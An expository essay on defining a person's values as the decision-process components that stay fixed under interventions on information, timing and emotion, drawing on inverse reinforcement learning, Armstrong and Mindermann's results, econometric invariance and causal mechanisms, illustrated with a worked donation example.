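# Defining values as the parts of a decision process that stay fixed under intervention

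## The problem of separating values from beliefs and biases

A decision process is everything that happens inside a person, an animal or a machine between meeting a situation and acting. People usually explain a choice by splitting this process into parts. A *belief* is something the person takes to be true, for example that a charity's wells reduce disease. A *value* is what the person ultimately wants. The *planner* is whatever turns values into choices, including reasoning, habit and mistakes. A *bias* is a systematic feature of choice that an observer counts as a mistake rather than as part of what the person wants.

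We can directly observe only people's choices. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference. Since 2000, computer scientists have used a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses observed behaviour to infer a *reward function*, a numerical score for each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both bodies of work in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that both rest on the assumption that people act to maximise the reward they expect.

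People often fail to act in line with their values, and they fail in regular ways. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The usual explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, rather than a desire to lose sleep and be late. But the same behaviour would also fit a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes the wrong bias can therefore infer the wrong values. For example, an observer who attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for immediate rewards could conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing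 it again.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a way of writing down which parts of a system produce which others. It has variables, and for each variable a rule that produces it from its direct causes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write each rule in the form

X := f(direct causes of X, U)

where U is noise that stands for everything the model leaves out. The rule f is the *mechanism* for X. The sign ":=" runs one way only: the right-hand side produces the left, so nobody can rearrange the line as they would an ordinary equation.

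An *intervention* is a change that someone makes to one part of the system from outside. In the simplest case, it replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes whose activity correlates equally well with a bodily trait. Switching off the first gene lowers the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but switching off the second does nothing because it only shares a cause with the trait. Measuring the correlations without intervening would not reveal this difference.

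The same vocabulary applies to decisions. The variables might be what a donor believes about a charity, the donor's mood, and the donation. Showing the donor an audit of the charity is an intervention on belief. A *component* of the decision process is one of its mechanisms, or a number inside a mechanism, such as how strongly the donor weighs other people's welfare. A component is *invariant* under a set of interventions if none of them changes it.

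### A donation as a running example

Suppose a person donates to a charity whenever the following quantity is positive:

D = g·w·q·δ^t − λ·c

The first term is the pull of helping and the second is the pain of paying.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | benefit the person believes the gift will bring | 5 | the person |
| w | weight on helping | 2 | the person |
| δ | discount factor: the share of its worth that a benefit keeps for each period of delay | 0.9 | the person |
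| λ | extra weight on losses | 2 | the person |
| g | emotional gain, a multiplier that mood can turn up or down | 1 | the person |
| t | delay before the benefit arrives | 1 | the offer |
| c | cost of the gift | 4 | the offer |

With these numbers, the pull of helping is 1 × 2 × 5 × 0.9 = 9 and the pain of paying is 2 × 4 = 8. The pull is greater than the pain, so D is 1 and the person donates.

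Suppose an observer knows the form of the equation and can watch the person respond to every possible offer. The person accepts whenever the cost is below (g·w·q/λ)·δ^t, which at the baseline is 5 × 0.9^t. The highest acceptable cost is 5 for an immediate benefit, 4.50 after one period and 4.05 after two. From this series the observer can work out δ and that g·w·q/λ equals 5, but not g, w, q or λ individually. A donor who cares half as much about helping and believes the charity does twice as much good (w = 1, q = 10) would accept exactly the same offers. So would a donor who cares half as much and gives losses no extra weight (w = 1, λ = 1). Even a perfect measurement of λ would not show whether the extra weight on losses is a bias or simply how much this person values keeping money.

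Economists call this the identification problem. Rawat and Rust explain that in multi-step decisions, choices depend jointly on the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs, and the choices alone do not determine all three. Even if an observer knows the beliefs and the discount factor, many different reward functions produce the same behaviour. Given one such reward function, another can be built from any function h that assigns a number to each situation, by adding to each step's reward the discounted value of h that the person expects in the next situation and subtracting h in the present one. These changes cancel over time, so the choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this limit to the model itself, not to any estimation method. This causes practical problems when the environment changes, because reward functions that fit all past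 behaviour equally well can then lead to different predictions.

Extra information can help separate values from beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the rewards up to a constant. They also describe work on professional tennis, where the reward is obvious (the server wants to win), so researchers can infer what servers believe about each direction of serve.

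Beliefs are no easier to recover in general. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make strong assumptions in the observer's favour: the agent chooses optimally, the observer can see the utility it receives, and the agent correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the setting where it is observed. In their example, an AI system picks one of two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also matters. They construct two internal models that agree on every result in that setting. A second drug then holds every patient's blood pressure at one value. Under the first model, treatment 1 now yields an average utility of 0.8 and treatment 0 yields 0.2. Under the second, treatment 1 yields 0.4 and treatment 0 yields 0.8. The system's record is the same under both models, so an observer cannot know which treatment it would choose once the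 second drug is given.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

These results all assume an agent that pursues its rewards well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and asked what could still be inferred about an agent's preferences.

In their set-up, a *policy*, π, is a complete table of what the person does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, maps a reward function to a policy. Rationality, bias and false belief are all part of p. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows π perfectly and so can learn nothing more by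 watching.

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The theorem also guarantees that for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives, so that p(R) = π for any R. The second half follows from the definition of "able to produce". Perfect knowledge of behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward function at all, and restricts the planner very little.

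Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that someone who wants to help the person cannot even play it safe. The helper's regret is the gap between the best outcome available under a reward function R and the outcome the helper actually achieves. Whatever the helper does, the person's behaviour is consistent with some reward function under which this regret is at least half of the largest possible.

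Three compatible pairs deserve attention because they are so easy to build. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

- **The indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0).** The planner ignores its input and puts out π. On this account the donor wants nothing, and the donation is pure habit.
- **The greedy planner with reward R_π.** R_π gives 1 to whatever the person actually does in a situation and 0 to everything else. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate score, which by construction is the actual one. The donor wants to do precisely what they do, and has no biases because none are possible.
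- **The anti-greedy planner with reward −R_π.** The signs in the scores are reversed, and the planner picks the lowest score. The two reversals cancel. The donor detests every choice they make and makes it anyway.

Econometrics has a construction similar to the second pair. Rawat and Rust point out that an economist can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This model fits the data perfectly, and the behaviour is optimal for that reward, but the reward is generally not the true one.

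### Why a preference for simplicity does not remove them

Armstrong and Mindermann show in three steps that preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the three pairs. This preference is scientists' standard defence against explanations that look like tricks, as the pairs do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

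1. Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R), whatever it may be. A program that contains p and R can produce π with one more short instruction: run p on R.
2. Given π, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner needs "ignore the input and return π". The greedy pair needs "score 1 for a match with π, otherwise 0" and a loop that finds the highest score. The anti-greedy pair needs a minus sign or two more.
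3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair of all.

A similar argument applies to reversed values. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its input: −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So if a sensible account of the donor fits the behaviour, so does an account of nearly the same length in which the donor wants the opposite of everything the sensible account lists.

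Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and anyone can invent a language in which the sensible pair is one character long. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, in which the small operations above are short, but there is no settled definition of "reasonable". Still, it is hard to see what would justify using a language in which flipping a sign takes a long program, other than wanting a particular answer.

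They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and an adequate account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky studied a well-known puzzle about choice under risk, their participants differed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split into planner and reward therefore contains information about whoever made it, in addition to the information in π.

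The case against simplicity does not depend on the conjecture, because the three steps above work whichever pair is shortest. The conjecture may be wrong, since the shortest program that reproduces a human being may store goals in one place and reuse them, as well-organised software does. But even if the sensible pair were very short, it would only tie with the degenerate pairs and with its own reversal.

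Other measures do no better. Penalizing running time does not help, because the indifferent planner runs as fast as π. A limit on the reward's complexity alone still allows the zero reward, and a limit on the planner's complexity alone still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex also fails, because a simple rule can divide the situations into two groups, with the indifferent pair used in one and the greedy pair in the other.

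### Observing every mood and every piece of news

Another natural reply is that the observer should watch the person under many different conditions. Shah and colleagues considered a version that requires the planner to stay the same across similar tasks. This requirement makes arbitrary planners harder to defend, but it does not rule out reversed values. If the person is optimal for a reward R, then "minimises −R" describes the same behaviour on every task. To exclude that reading, they had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the rewards on some of the tasks. Their tests on simulated decision-makers gave mixed results. Learning the planner from data could beat a wrong assumption about it, but the errors of the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed the gains from learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*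 (2026) likewise finds that how much an observer can learn depends on the assumed model of the agent. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks as it learns, the observer can infer the agent's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing more about its preferences. A stronger assumption about how the agent chooses among inferior actions lets the observer estimate the whole reward function.

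Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up can include a person's whole history in the description of the situation. A situation can therefore cover an offer together with what the donor has heard, how the donor feels and when someone asks. Changing the donor's mood or telling the donor something new can then be treated as changing the situation.

Take the baseline donor. An audit lowers the believed benefit q from 5 to 4. The pull of helping falls to 7.2, D becomes −0.8, and the donor refuses. On another day there is no audit, but a bad mood lowers g from 1 to 0.8. D is again −0.8 and the donor again refuses. The policy table now has three rows:

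- no audit, ordinary mood: donate
- audit, ordinary mood: refuse
- no audit, bad mood: refuse

All three degenerate pairs fit this table as well as they fit the shorter one. The indifferent planner outputs the longer table. R_π assigns 1 to donating in the first row and to refusing in the other two. Adding rows for other delays, news or moods would not change this, because the construction works for a table of any size.

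If we look for values by searching behaviour alone for a reward that does not change, we will accept the degenerate answers along with the sensible one. In the indifferent pair, the reward is zero in every mood and after every piece of news, so it never changes. R_π is also a single fixed function, once it covers all the rows.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend the point to coercion by adding a switch to the situation. When the switch is off, the person acts normally. When it is on, someone has drugged the person or operated on their brain, and the person behaves as if pursuing a different goal. The person may still be rational and have acquired a new goal, or their values may be unchanged and the intervention may have disabled the planner that acted on them. Most people would choose the second explanation for forced brain surgery. The choice is much less clear for a bad mood, and in both cases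 the behaviour is compatible with either explanation.

### From behaviour to the process behind it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that separating values from biases requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as a value or an error that observation alone cannot supply. They argue that people must share many of these assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and when others are mistaken, and their judgments often agree.

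One can apply an assumption of this kind to the inside of the process. In an appendix they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but the programs behind them differ, since one computes its estimate from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Someone who could read Alice's program could tell which goal she has, provided that the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. Armstrong later developed this contrast between observing an agent's behavior and reading its program into a scheme of levels of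 access to an agent.

An experimenter could also deal Alice worse cards while Bob's manner stayed the same. Only the first program would respond. That difference would appear in her behaviour too, but behaviour is evidence about money or charm only if the observer already assumes something about how Alice turns goals into moves. A causal model of her decision process makes that assumption explicit by naming the components and specifying which of them each intervention should change.

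A causal model alone does not show which components of a decision process are values. In the donation example, it contains five numbers, q, w, δ, λ and g, and nothing in the model singles out any of them as a value. The proposal adds a rule for choosing among them. A person's values are the components that stay fixed under changes to what the person knows, their emotional state, and the timing of the outcomes or the question. Which components qualify may depend on exactly which changes are on that list. It remains open which changes the list should include, and whether any component of a real decision process stays fixed under all of them.

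## The case for defining values as what stays fixed

Economists faced a related problem in the 1930s and 1940s. They had equations that fitted past data closely but failed when conditions changed, and they wanted to know which equations would still hold. Their answer is the oldest part of the case for defining a person's values as whatever stays fixed.

### Autonomous relations

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained the difference with a car. Suppose someone drives along a flat, dry road and measures the car's top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The relation may be very accurate, and it is enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it depends on every working part of the car, so it can fail if any part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction describe how individual parts work, and they still hold however the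 other parts change. Haavelmo called such relations *autonomous*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Haavelmo imagined all the structures an economy could conceivably have, and counted a relation as more autonomous the more of them it holds in. A relation derived by combining several others, like the one between pedal and speed, is never more autonomous than the relations it came from. Autonomy is also relative, because any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that holds under more kinds of change. An economist therefore has to decide which changes are "reasonable" to guard against, and Haavelmo thought this took intuition and factual knowledge. Leonid Hurwicz later made the same relativity part of what economists mean by structure.

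Haavelmo also placed preferences in a causal chain. A person faces certain conditions, the person's preferences rank the available options, and a "best decision" follows. If each set of conditions leads to exactly one best decision, an economist can leave out the preferences and relate decisions directly to conditions. That relation still depends on the person's preferences, so it holds only while they stay the same.

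### Parameters that policy does not alter

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the forecasting models of his day on these grounds. The models consisted of equations for consumption, investment and wages, with numbers that economists had estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, economists changed the policy variables and left the estimated numbers alone. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decision rules, which people choose partly based on the policy they expect. When policy changes, the rules change, and so the estimated numbers change too.

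One of his examples is a consumer who spends a constant share of her long-run income. In the past, some changes in her income lasted and others did not, so she has learned to respond to a raise gradually. An economist can fit an equation to this behaviour and forecast her spending well. The government then announces a permanent supplement to her income. She knows it will last, so she immediately raises her spending by the full share of the supplement, while the equation still predicts a gradual rise. She still spends the same share of her long-run income, but she now forecasts that income differently.

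These errors can be large. Economists had predicted the effect of investment tax credits by treating every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that the effect could be about seven times what they predicted if firms expected credits to come often and end quickly, because firms would hurry to invest while a credit lasted. The factor was about 4.5 for a credit that was off for five years on average and then on for one.

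Another of his examples contains a product of a taste and a belief, much like g·w·q in the donation example. Suppliers see the price of their own good but not the general level of prices, and they produce more when they think their own price has risen relative to others. Their response to an unexpected price rise is b·s. The number b reflects technology, such as how easily goods can be stored, and people's willingness to work more today and less tomorrow. The number s is the share of the price rise that suppliers take to be specific to their own good:

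s = (variance of relative prices) / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, s is 1/2. If a new policy triples the variance of the general price level, s falls to 1/4, which halves the response of output to prices even though b has not changed. Lucas expected b to be reasonably stable over time and across similar economies, and s to change with policy.

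Lucas and Sargent (1978) concluded in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* that no model can guide policy unless its users know which parameters stay fixed when policy changes. They added that the data alone do not provide this knowledge, because of the identification problem.

Modern economists still work this way. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, define structure as whatever stays invariant when the environment changes. They add that economists do not always need to know it. Earlier wage changes may be enough to show how a wage rise affects working hours, but predicting the effect of a first-ever income tax with complicated brackets may require knowing people's preferences between income and leisure. The standard method for finding these preferences assumes that the economist has correctly identified what people are trying to achieve and that people choose the best way to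 achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped those assumptions, so economists' success in recovering preferences does not refute their result.

Lucas's argument shows that decision rules can change when policy does, even if they fit past data well. It gives much less support to the idea that tastes stay fixed, which Lucas stated as an expectation. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) observed that economists had spent years looking for "deep" parameters but had made relatively little effort to test how much the Lucas critique matters in practice.

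### Stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes do not change capriciously or differ much between people. They argued that economists should therefore explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, including hidden prices such as the time and skill that an activity takes.

Stigler and Becker's test cases include addictions, which look like changes of taste. For example, a person who listens to a lot of good music often comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker assume that people want music *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and from skill built up by past listening. As the skill grows, each unit of appreciation takes less listening time, so the person consumes more of it, with the same tastes as before.

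Heroin has the opposite effect on later production. Each dose reduces a person's ability to produce euphoria in future, so the same euphoria takes more heroin and the person ends up with less of it. But if the person's demand for euphoria falls only slightly as it becomes harder to produce, they take more and more heroin.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their claim directly. They ask economists to judge it by how useful it is compared with attributing behaviour to differences in tastes and looking no further. This makes the claim weaker than it first appears. An economist who can assume an unobserved stock of skill can reconcile many changes in behaviour with constant tastes, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate planners can reconcile any behaviour with any reward. The account has content where it makes predictions, such as their prediction that a tax will reduce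 consumption of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and consumption of beneficially addictive goods much more.

They also say in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no time preference, meaning that a person would not value a benefit less merely because it came later. This has an odd consequence for the donation example, where the donor's discount factor of 0.9 would need another explanation, such as a risk that the charity closes before it digs the well.

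So far, stability has mattered because it helps economists predict behaviour. Rosenberg, in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, notes that economists use tastes, together with expectations, to explain choices, and also to judge which arrangements are good for people. This second use connects tastes with values. If the same parameters serve both purposes, we can learn what people want by finding the parameters that stay fixed. But Lucas's argument doesn't show that they do, and a parameter can be excellent for prediction because it represents a permanent mistake.

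There is still a practical reason to link the two. Suppose an assistant sees the baseline donor give to a charity and sets up a monthly payment. After a bad audit, the donor no longer wants to give to that charity. An assistant that served the donor's weight on helping would move the money to a better charity. People reason similarly when they advise a friend to sleep on a decision, or ask whether an angry colleague will still want to resign next week. They treat the wish that remains after the change as a better guide to what the person wants.

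### Independent mechanisms

Computer scientists reached a similar idea through the failures of machine learning. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of an image-recognition system that fails to recognise a cow on a beach because cows and beaches rarely appeared together in its training pictures. The system has learned a relation that holds only while the mix of pictures stays the same, like the relation between gas pedal and speed.

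*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) builds on the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. Mechanisms are independent in that changing one does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

The principle suggests a particular way of writing down the probabilities of a system's variables. Let PAᵢ stand for the direct causes of the variable Xᵢ. The causal factorization is

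P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × P(X₂ | PA₂) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Each factor gives the probability of one variable given its direct causes, so it represents one mechanism. Probability theory allows many other factorizations of the same system, including ones that run from effects to causes. All of these factorizations describe the same data equally well, but they behave differently when something in the system changes.

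Suppose that 80% of charities receive a good audit, and that 90% of people donate after a good audit and 20% after a bad one. Then charities get worse, and only 40% receive a good audit.

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *From cause to effect* | | |
| Share of audits that are good | 80% | 40% |
| Share who donate after a good audit | 90% | 90% |
| Share who donate after a bad audit | 20% | 20% |
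| *From effect to cause* | | |
| Share who donate | 76% | 48% |
| Share of donors who saw a good audit | 95% | 75% |
| Share of refusers who saw a good audit | 33% | 8% |

In the causal direction, one number changes and the way people respond to audits stays the same, whereas in the other direction every number changes even though nothing about the people is different. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this pattern in the *sparse mechanism shift hypothesis*, according to which small changes in the data distribution usually show up in only a few factors of the causal factorization. A researcher who sees the same system under several conditions can therefore prefer the model in which the fewest mechanisms change.

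Applied to values, this standard compares descriptions by how they change across conditions, which Armstrong and Mindermann's measures of simplicity did not do. By this standard, a model in which an audit alters one belief is better than one in which the audit alters the donor's beliefs, weights and habits all at once.

The principle is easier to accept for physical systems than for minds. If wanting to help makes a donor overrate the charities she supports, a change in w also changes how she forms q, so the mechanisms influence one another. Someone who knew how much she cared about animals might also guess how she would read a report on farming, so one mechanism would carry information about another. Schölkopf and colleagues propose sparse shifts as a hypothesis, and experiments would have to test whether human decisions fit it.

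### The criterion

The full criterion seems to have no single author. Frisch and Haavelmo contributed the idea of invariance under a class of changes, and Lucas contributed the search for fixed parameters behind people's decision rules. The use of tastes to measure welfare comes from economics more generally, and the separation into independent mechanisms comes from causal modelling. Together, these ideas give the following definition.

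Let I be an *intervention set*, meaning a chosen collection of interventions on a decision process, and let m be a component of a causal model of that process. Then m is a *value component relative to I* if both of these conditions hold:

1. After every intervention in I, m is the same as it was before.
2. Choices depend on m. In at least one situation, replacing m with some other component m′ and leaving everything else alone would change the probability of some choice.

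The second condition adapts Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's definition of a causal effect, by which X affects Y if setting X to two different values would give Y different distributions. The condition excludes the indifferent planner's zero reward, because replacing that reward would not change what the person does.

A component can meet the second condition even if it has made no difference so far. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, the difference it would make if it varied, from its factual influence, the difference its variation made in a particular set of data. The criterion requires potential, not factual, influence, so someone who has never had an opportunity to steal may value honesty even if that value has never affected their choices.

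The words "relative to I" are essential. If V(I) is the set of value components relative to I, then for any two intervention sets I and J

V(I ∪ J) = V(I) ∩ V(J)

because a component stays fixed under all the interventions in both sets exactly when it stays fixed under each set. Adding interventions can therefore remove components from the list but never add any. With no interventions at all, everything on which choices depends would count as a value. With a large enough set, perhaps nothing would.

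The first condition is about the component, not about whether a variable keeps its current value. Suppose the donor reads one report that the charity wastes money and another that its wells last longer than expected. The two reports may cancel out and leave q at 5, although both affected the donor's belief. A variable can also change while the weight on helping, w, stays fixed. The donor's wish to give to this particular charity depends on w·q, which falls from 10 to 8 after a bad audit, while w is still 2.

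Haavelmo and the statistician Herman Wold disagreed about this kind of distinction in a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a publication of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Haavelmo suggested that the link between the past and a new economic regime might be the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x. Wold replied that he did not see the difference. If y = βx, he asked, what does βx give except the expected value of y? He was right about that simple equation, where β and the expected y for a given x can only change together. But the distinction matters whenever a fixed parameter combines with something that changes, as in Lucas's supply example, where the expected output for a given price rise halves while b stays the same.

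### Three interventions on the donor

The donation example shows how the criterion works. For the baseline donor, D = g·w·q·δ^t − λ·c = 1, so the donor gives. An *informational intervention* changes what the person knows or believes; a *temporal intervention* changes when outcomes arrive or when someone asks the person; and an *emotional intervention* changes mood, arousal or bodily state. The table applies one intervention of each kind to the baseline. Its last column gives the highest cost the donor would accept for a benefit that arrives after t periods.

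| Intervention | What changes | D | Choice | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 1 | donate | 5 × 0.9^t |
| Worse news | q falls from 5 to 4 | −0.8 | refuse | 4 × 0.9^t |
| Longer delay | t rises from 1 to 3 | −0.71 | refuse | 5 × 0.9^t |
| Anger | g falls from 1 to 0.5 | −3.5 | refuse | 2.5 × 0.9^t |

The choice flips every time, while w, δ and λ stay the same. Choices depend on w, δ and λ, so all three are value components relative to this intervention set. The news changes the belief q and the anger changes the emotional gain g, so neither is a value component. The delay t is part of the offer, so it isn't a candidate.

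This result depends on having written the changes into the model. An observer who saw only the donor's behaviour could confirm less. From the donor's responses to offers made after each intervention, the observer would see that the highest acceptable cost still falls by 10% per period, which supports the claim that δ stays at 0.9. The longer delay doesn't shift the curve and only moves the donor to a later point on it.

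The evidence about w and λ is much weaker, because we cannot separate them from g and q by looking at offers alone. The drop from 5 to 4 after the bad audit would also follow if w fell to 1.6 or λ rose to 2.5. The drop to 2.5 after the anger would also follow if, for the next hour, the donor cared half as much about helping.

To conclude that w stayed fixed, the observer needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that a given change affects one component but not another. It seems reasonable to assume that an audit changes the donor's beliefs about the charity but not how much the donor cares about people who need water. The corresponding assumption about anger is far more doubtful, because many people would describe anger as a temporary change in what they want.

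The criterion also passes some components that may not be values. One is λ, the extra weight on losses, which many economists regard as a bias, and some biases are as stable as anything else about a person. A more detailed model would also include the rule the donor uses to turn audits into beliefs. A bad audit changes the donor's belief but not this rule, and the donor's choices depend on the rule, so it would pass too. But the rule describes how the donor learns from evidence, not what the donor wants. The criterion can rule out candidates, but someone still has to decide which of the remaining components are the right kind of thing to be values.

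### What looking inside adds

In 2020, Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to an agent. With *black-box* access, an observer can put the agent in any situation and record what it does. With *white-box* access, the observer can also follow the agent's algorithm step by step, but its parts are not labeled. *Structured white-box* access adds labels showing which part holds the beliefs, which holds the preferences and which selects actions.

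White-box access would solve the donor problem above. An observer who could read every number in the donor's decision process before and after an audit would see which ones had changed and would not need an exclusion restriction.

It would also help with the greedy planner, whose reward function R_π meets both conditions of the criterion if behaviour is the only evidence. But as a claim about what happens inside the donor, R_π implies that the donor consults a list of correct answers for every situation. Someone who could follow the process would instead find a calculation with beliefs and weights.

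Several algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so an observer with only black-box access has to choose between them. Armstrong thinks preferring simple explanations works well here. For example, it rules out algorithms with useless extra steps.

He does not think it works for the next step, from an algorithm to its labels. An agent might have two parts that each receive observations and pass their results to a third, which selects an action. An observer could call the first part "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round, without changing the shape of the diagram.

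The observer could also move the boundaries between "beliefs", "preferences" and the action selector. If "preferences" covers nearly the whole agent, the result resembles the greedy planner. If "beliefs" and "preferences" only carry observations to a huge action selector, the result is close to the indifferent planner. Both divisions are simpler than the sensible one because they don't require specifying where the sensible boundaries lie.

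Armstrong proposes saying more about what the labels mean. One of his suggestions is that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs, so that observations have a smaller or slower effect on the part labelled "preferences". In the donation example, an audit changes q but not w, so this criterion makes q the better candidate for a belief.

This suggestion comes closest to the invariance criterion, but Armstrong asks only that preferences change slowly, since real people's preferences do respond to what they observe. He also treats it as one assumption among many. An observer could add that sudden changes in preference tend to accompany personal crises, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Such assumptions have to come from people's judgments, because observation can reveal the algorithm but not how to label its parts.

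The slower standard suits people better than the strict one, which a single change in someone's values would violate. But on its own it is still too broad, because it would also count as values a person's belief that fire burns and many habits, which hardly ever change.

One reader replied to Armstrong that separating preferences from the rest is often the simplest way to describe an agent. For example, hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period. Someone who knows that each team wants to put the puck in its opponents' net only has to update where the nets are, while someone who has described the players' movements without mentioning what the teams want has to rewrite most of the description. This illustrates the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is probably the best reason to expect that a decision process has a part worth calling its values.

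Armstrong answered that humans find such divisions simple because they already have a theory of mind, an ability to explain behaviour by what others believe and want. An agent without that ability might not find them simple. He considered this an empirical question. In the optimistic case, a few assumptions about what preferences are would let an algorithm pick out a person's preferences. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are so intertwined that even many labelled examples would not separate them.

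## The objection that choosing the interventions is choosing the values

Under the criterion, a component counts as a value only relative to an intervention set I, and someone has to choose I. The objection is that whoever chooses I also chooses the values, so searching for what stays fixed only recovers that choice. One can argue for this by varying the interventions while keeping the causal model the same (the *selection argument*) or by doing the reverse (the *absorption argument*).

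### The selection argument

Enlarging the set of interventions can only remove components from the list of values. According to the selection argument, every component that choices depend on is also a value relative to some set of interventions.

Let F(m) be the set of all interventions that leave a component m unchanged. If choices depend on m, then m is a value component relative to F(m) and to any subset of F(m). It stops being one as soon as the set includes a single intervention from outside F(m).

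If each component can be changed without changing the others, an observer can choose interventions that produce any list of values, not just one that includes a favourite component. Let S be any list of components on which choices depend. For each component not in S, the observer puts into I one intervention that changes only that component. Only the components in S then stay fixed under every intervention in I, so V(I) = S. The donation example has five numbers that belong to the person (q, w, δ, λ and g), so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible lists of values, including the empty one, and each has an intervention set that produces it.

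The principle of independent causal mechanisms, which was part of the argument for the criterion, makes this easier. If changing one mechanism never changes another, anyone who can change a mechanism can change it alone.

The table shows the effect of editing the set for the baseline donor. The film, a moving one about villages without water, raises the weight on helping, w, from 2 to 3. The training removes loss aversion by lowering λ from 2 to 1.

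| Intervention set | Components that change | Value components |
|---|---|---|
| news, delay, anger | q, g | w, δ, λ |
| delay, anger | g | q, w, δ, λ |
| news, delay, anger, film | q, g, w | δ, λ |
| news, delay, anger, training | q, g, λ | w, δ |

If the observer leaves out the news, the donor's belief about how much good the wells do counts as a value. If the observer includes the film, concern for people who need water no longer counts, although patience and the dislike of losses still do. Including the training instead removes the dislike of losses from the donor's values. An observer has a reason to include the training if they think loss aversion is a bias, and to leave it out if they think it is ordinary caution, so their opinion of λ determines whether it counts as a value.

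A defender could answer that we can't edit the set freely, because the proposal already limits it to changes in information, timing and emotional state. But the film both informs the donor and stirs the donor's feelings, so it qualifies on either count, and once it is included, w no longer counts as a value. The defender could exclude the film for changing what the donor values, but that requires already knowing what the donor values, which the criterion was supposed to determine.

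The names of the kinds of intervention are also too coarse. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, point out that the effect of changing a quantity often depends on how someone changes it. A strict speed limit reduces the traffic on a road by sending drivers onto other roads, while better public transport reduces it without diverting them. "Lowering the donor's mood" is at least as vague as "reducing traffic". Hunger, a sad song and a quarrel with the charity's director could all lower the donor's mood by the same amount but affect different components.

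Still, the selection argument is weaker than it sounds, because people choose the set of interventions but not what each intervention does. If every piece of news that changes q also changes w, then any set that leaves w fixed leaves q fixed too, so no set can keep w while dropping q. The 32 lists are available only if the components can change separately. An observer who adopts a general description of the set, such as "all accurate news about the charity", before seeing any results may also be surprised by which components stay fixed. For example, the donor's concern for villagers might vanish when the donor learns how they vote.

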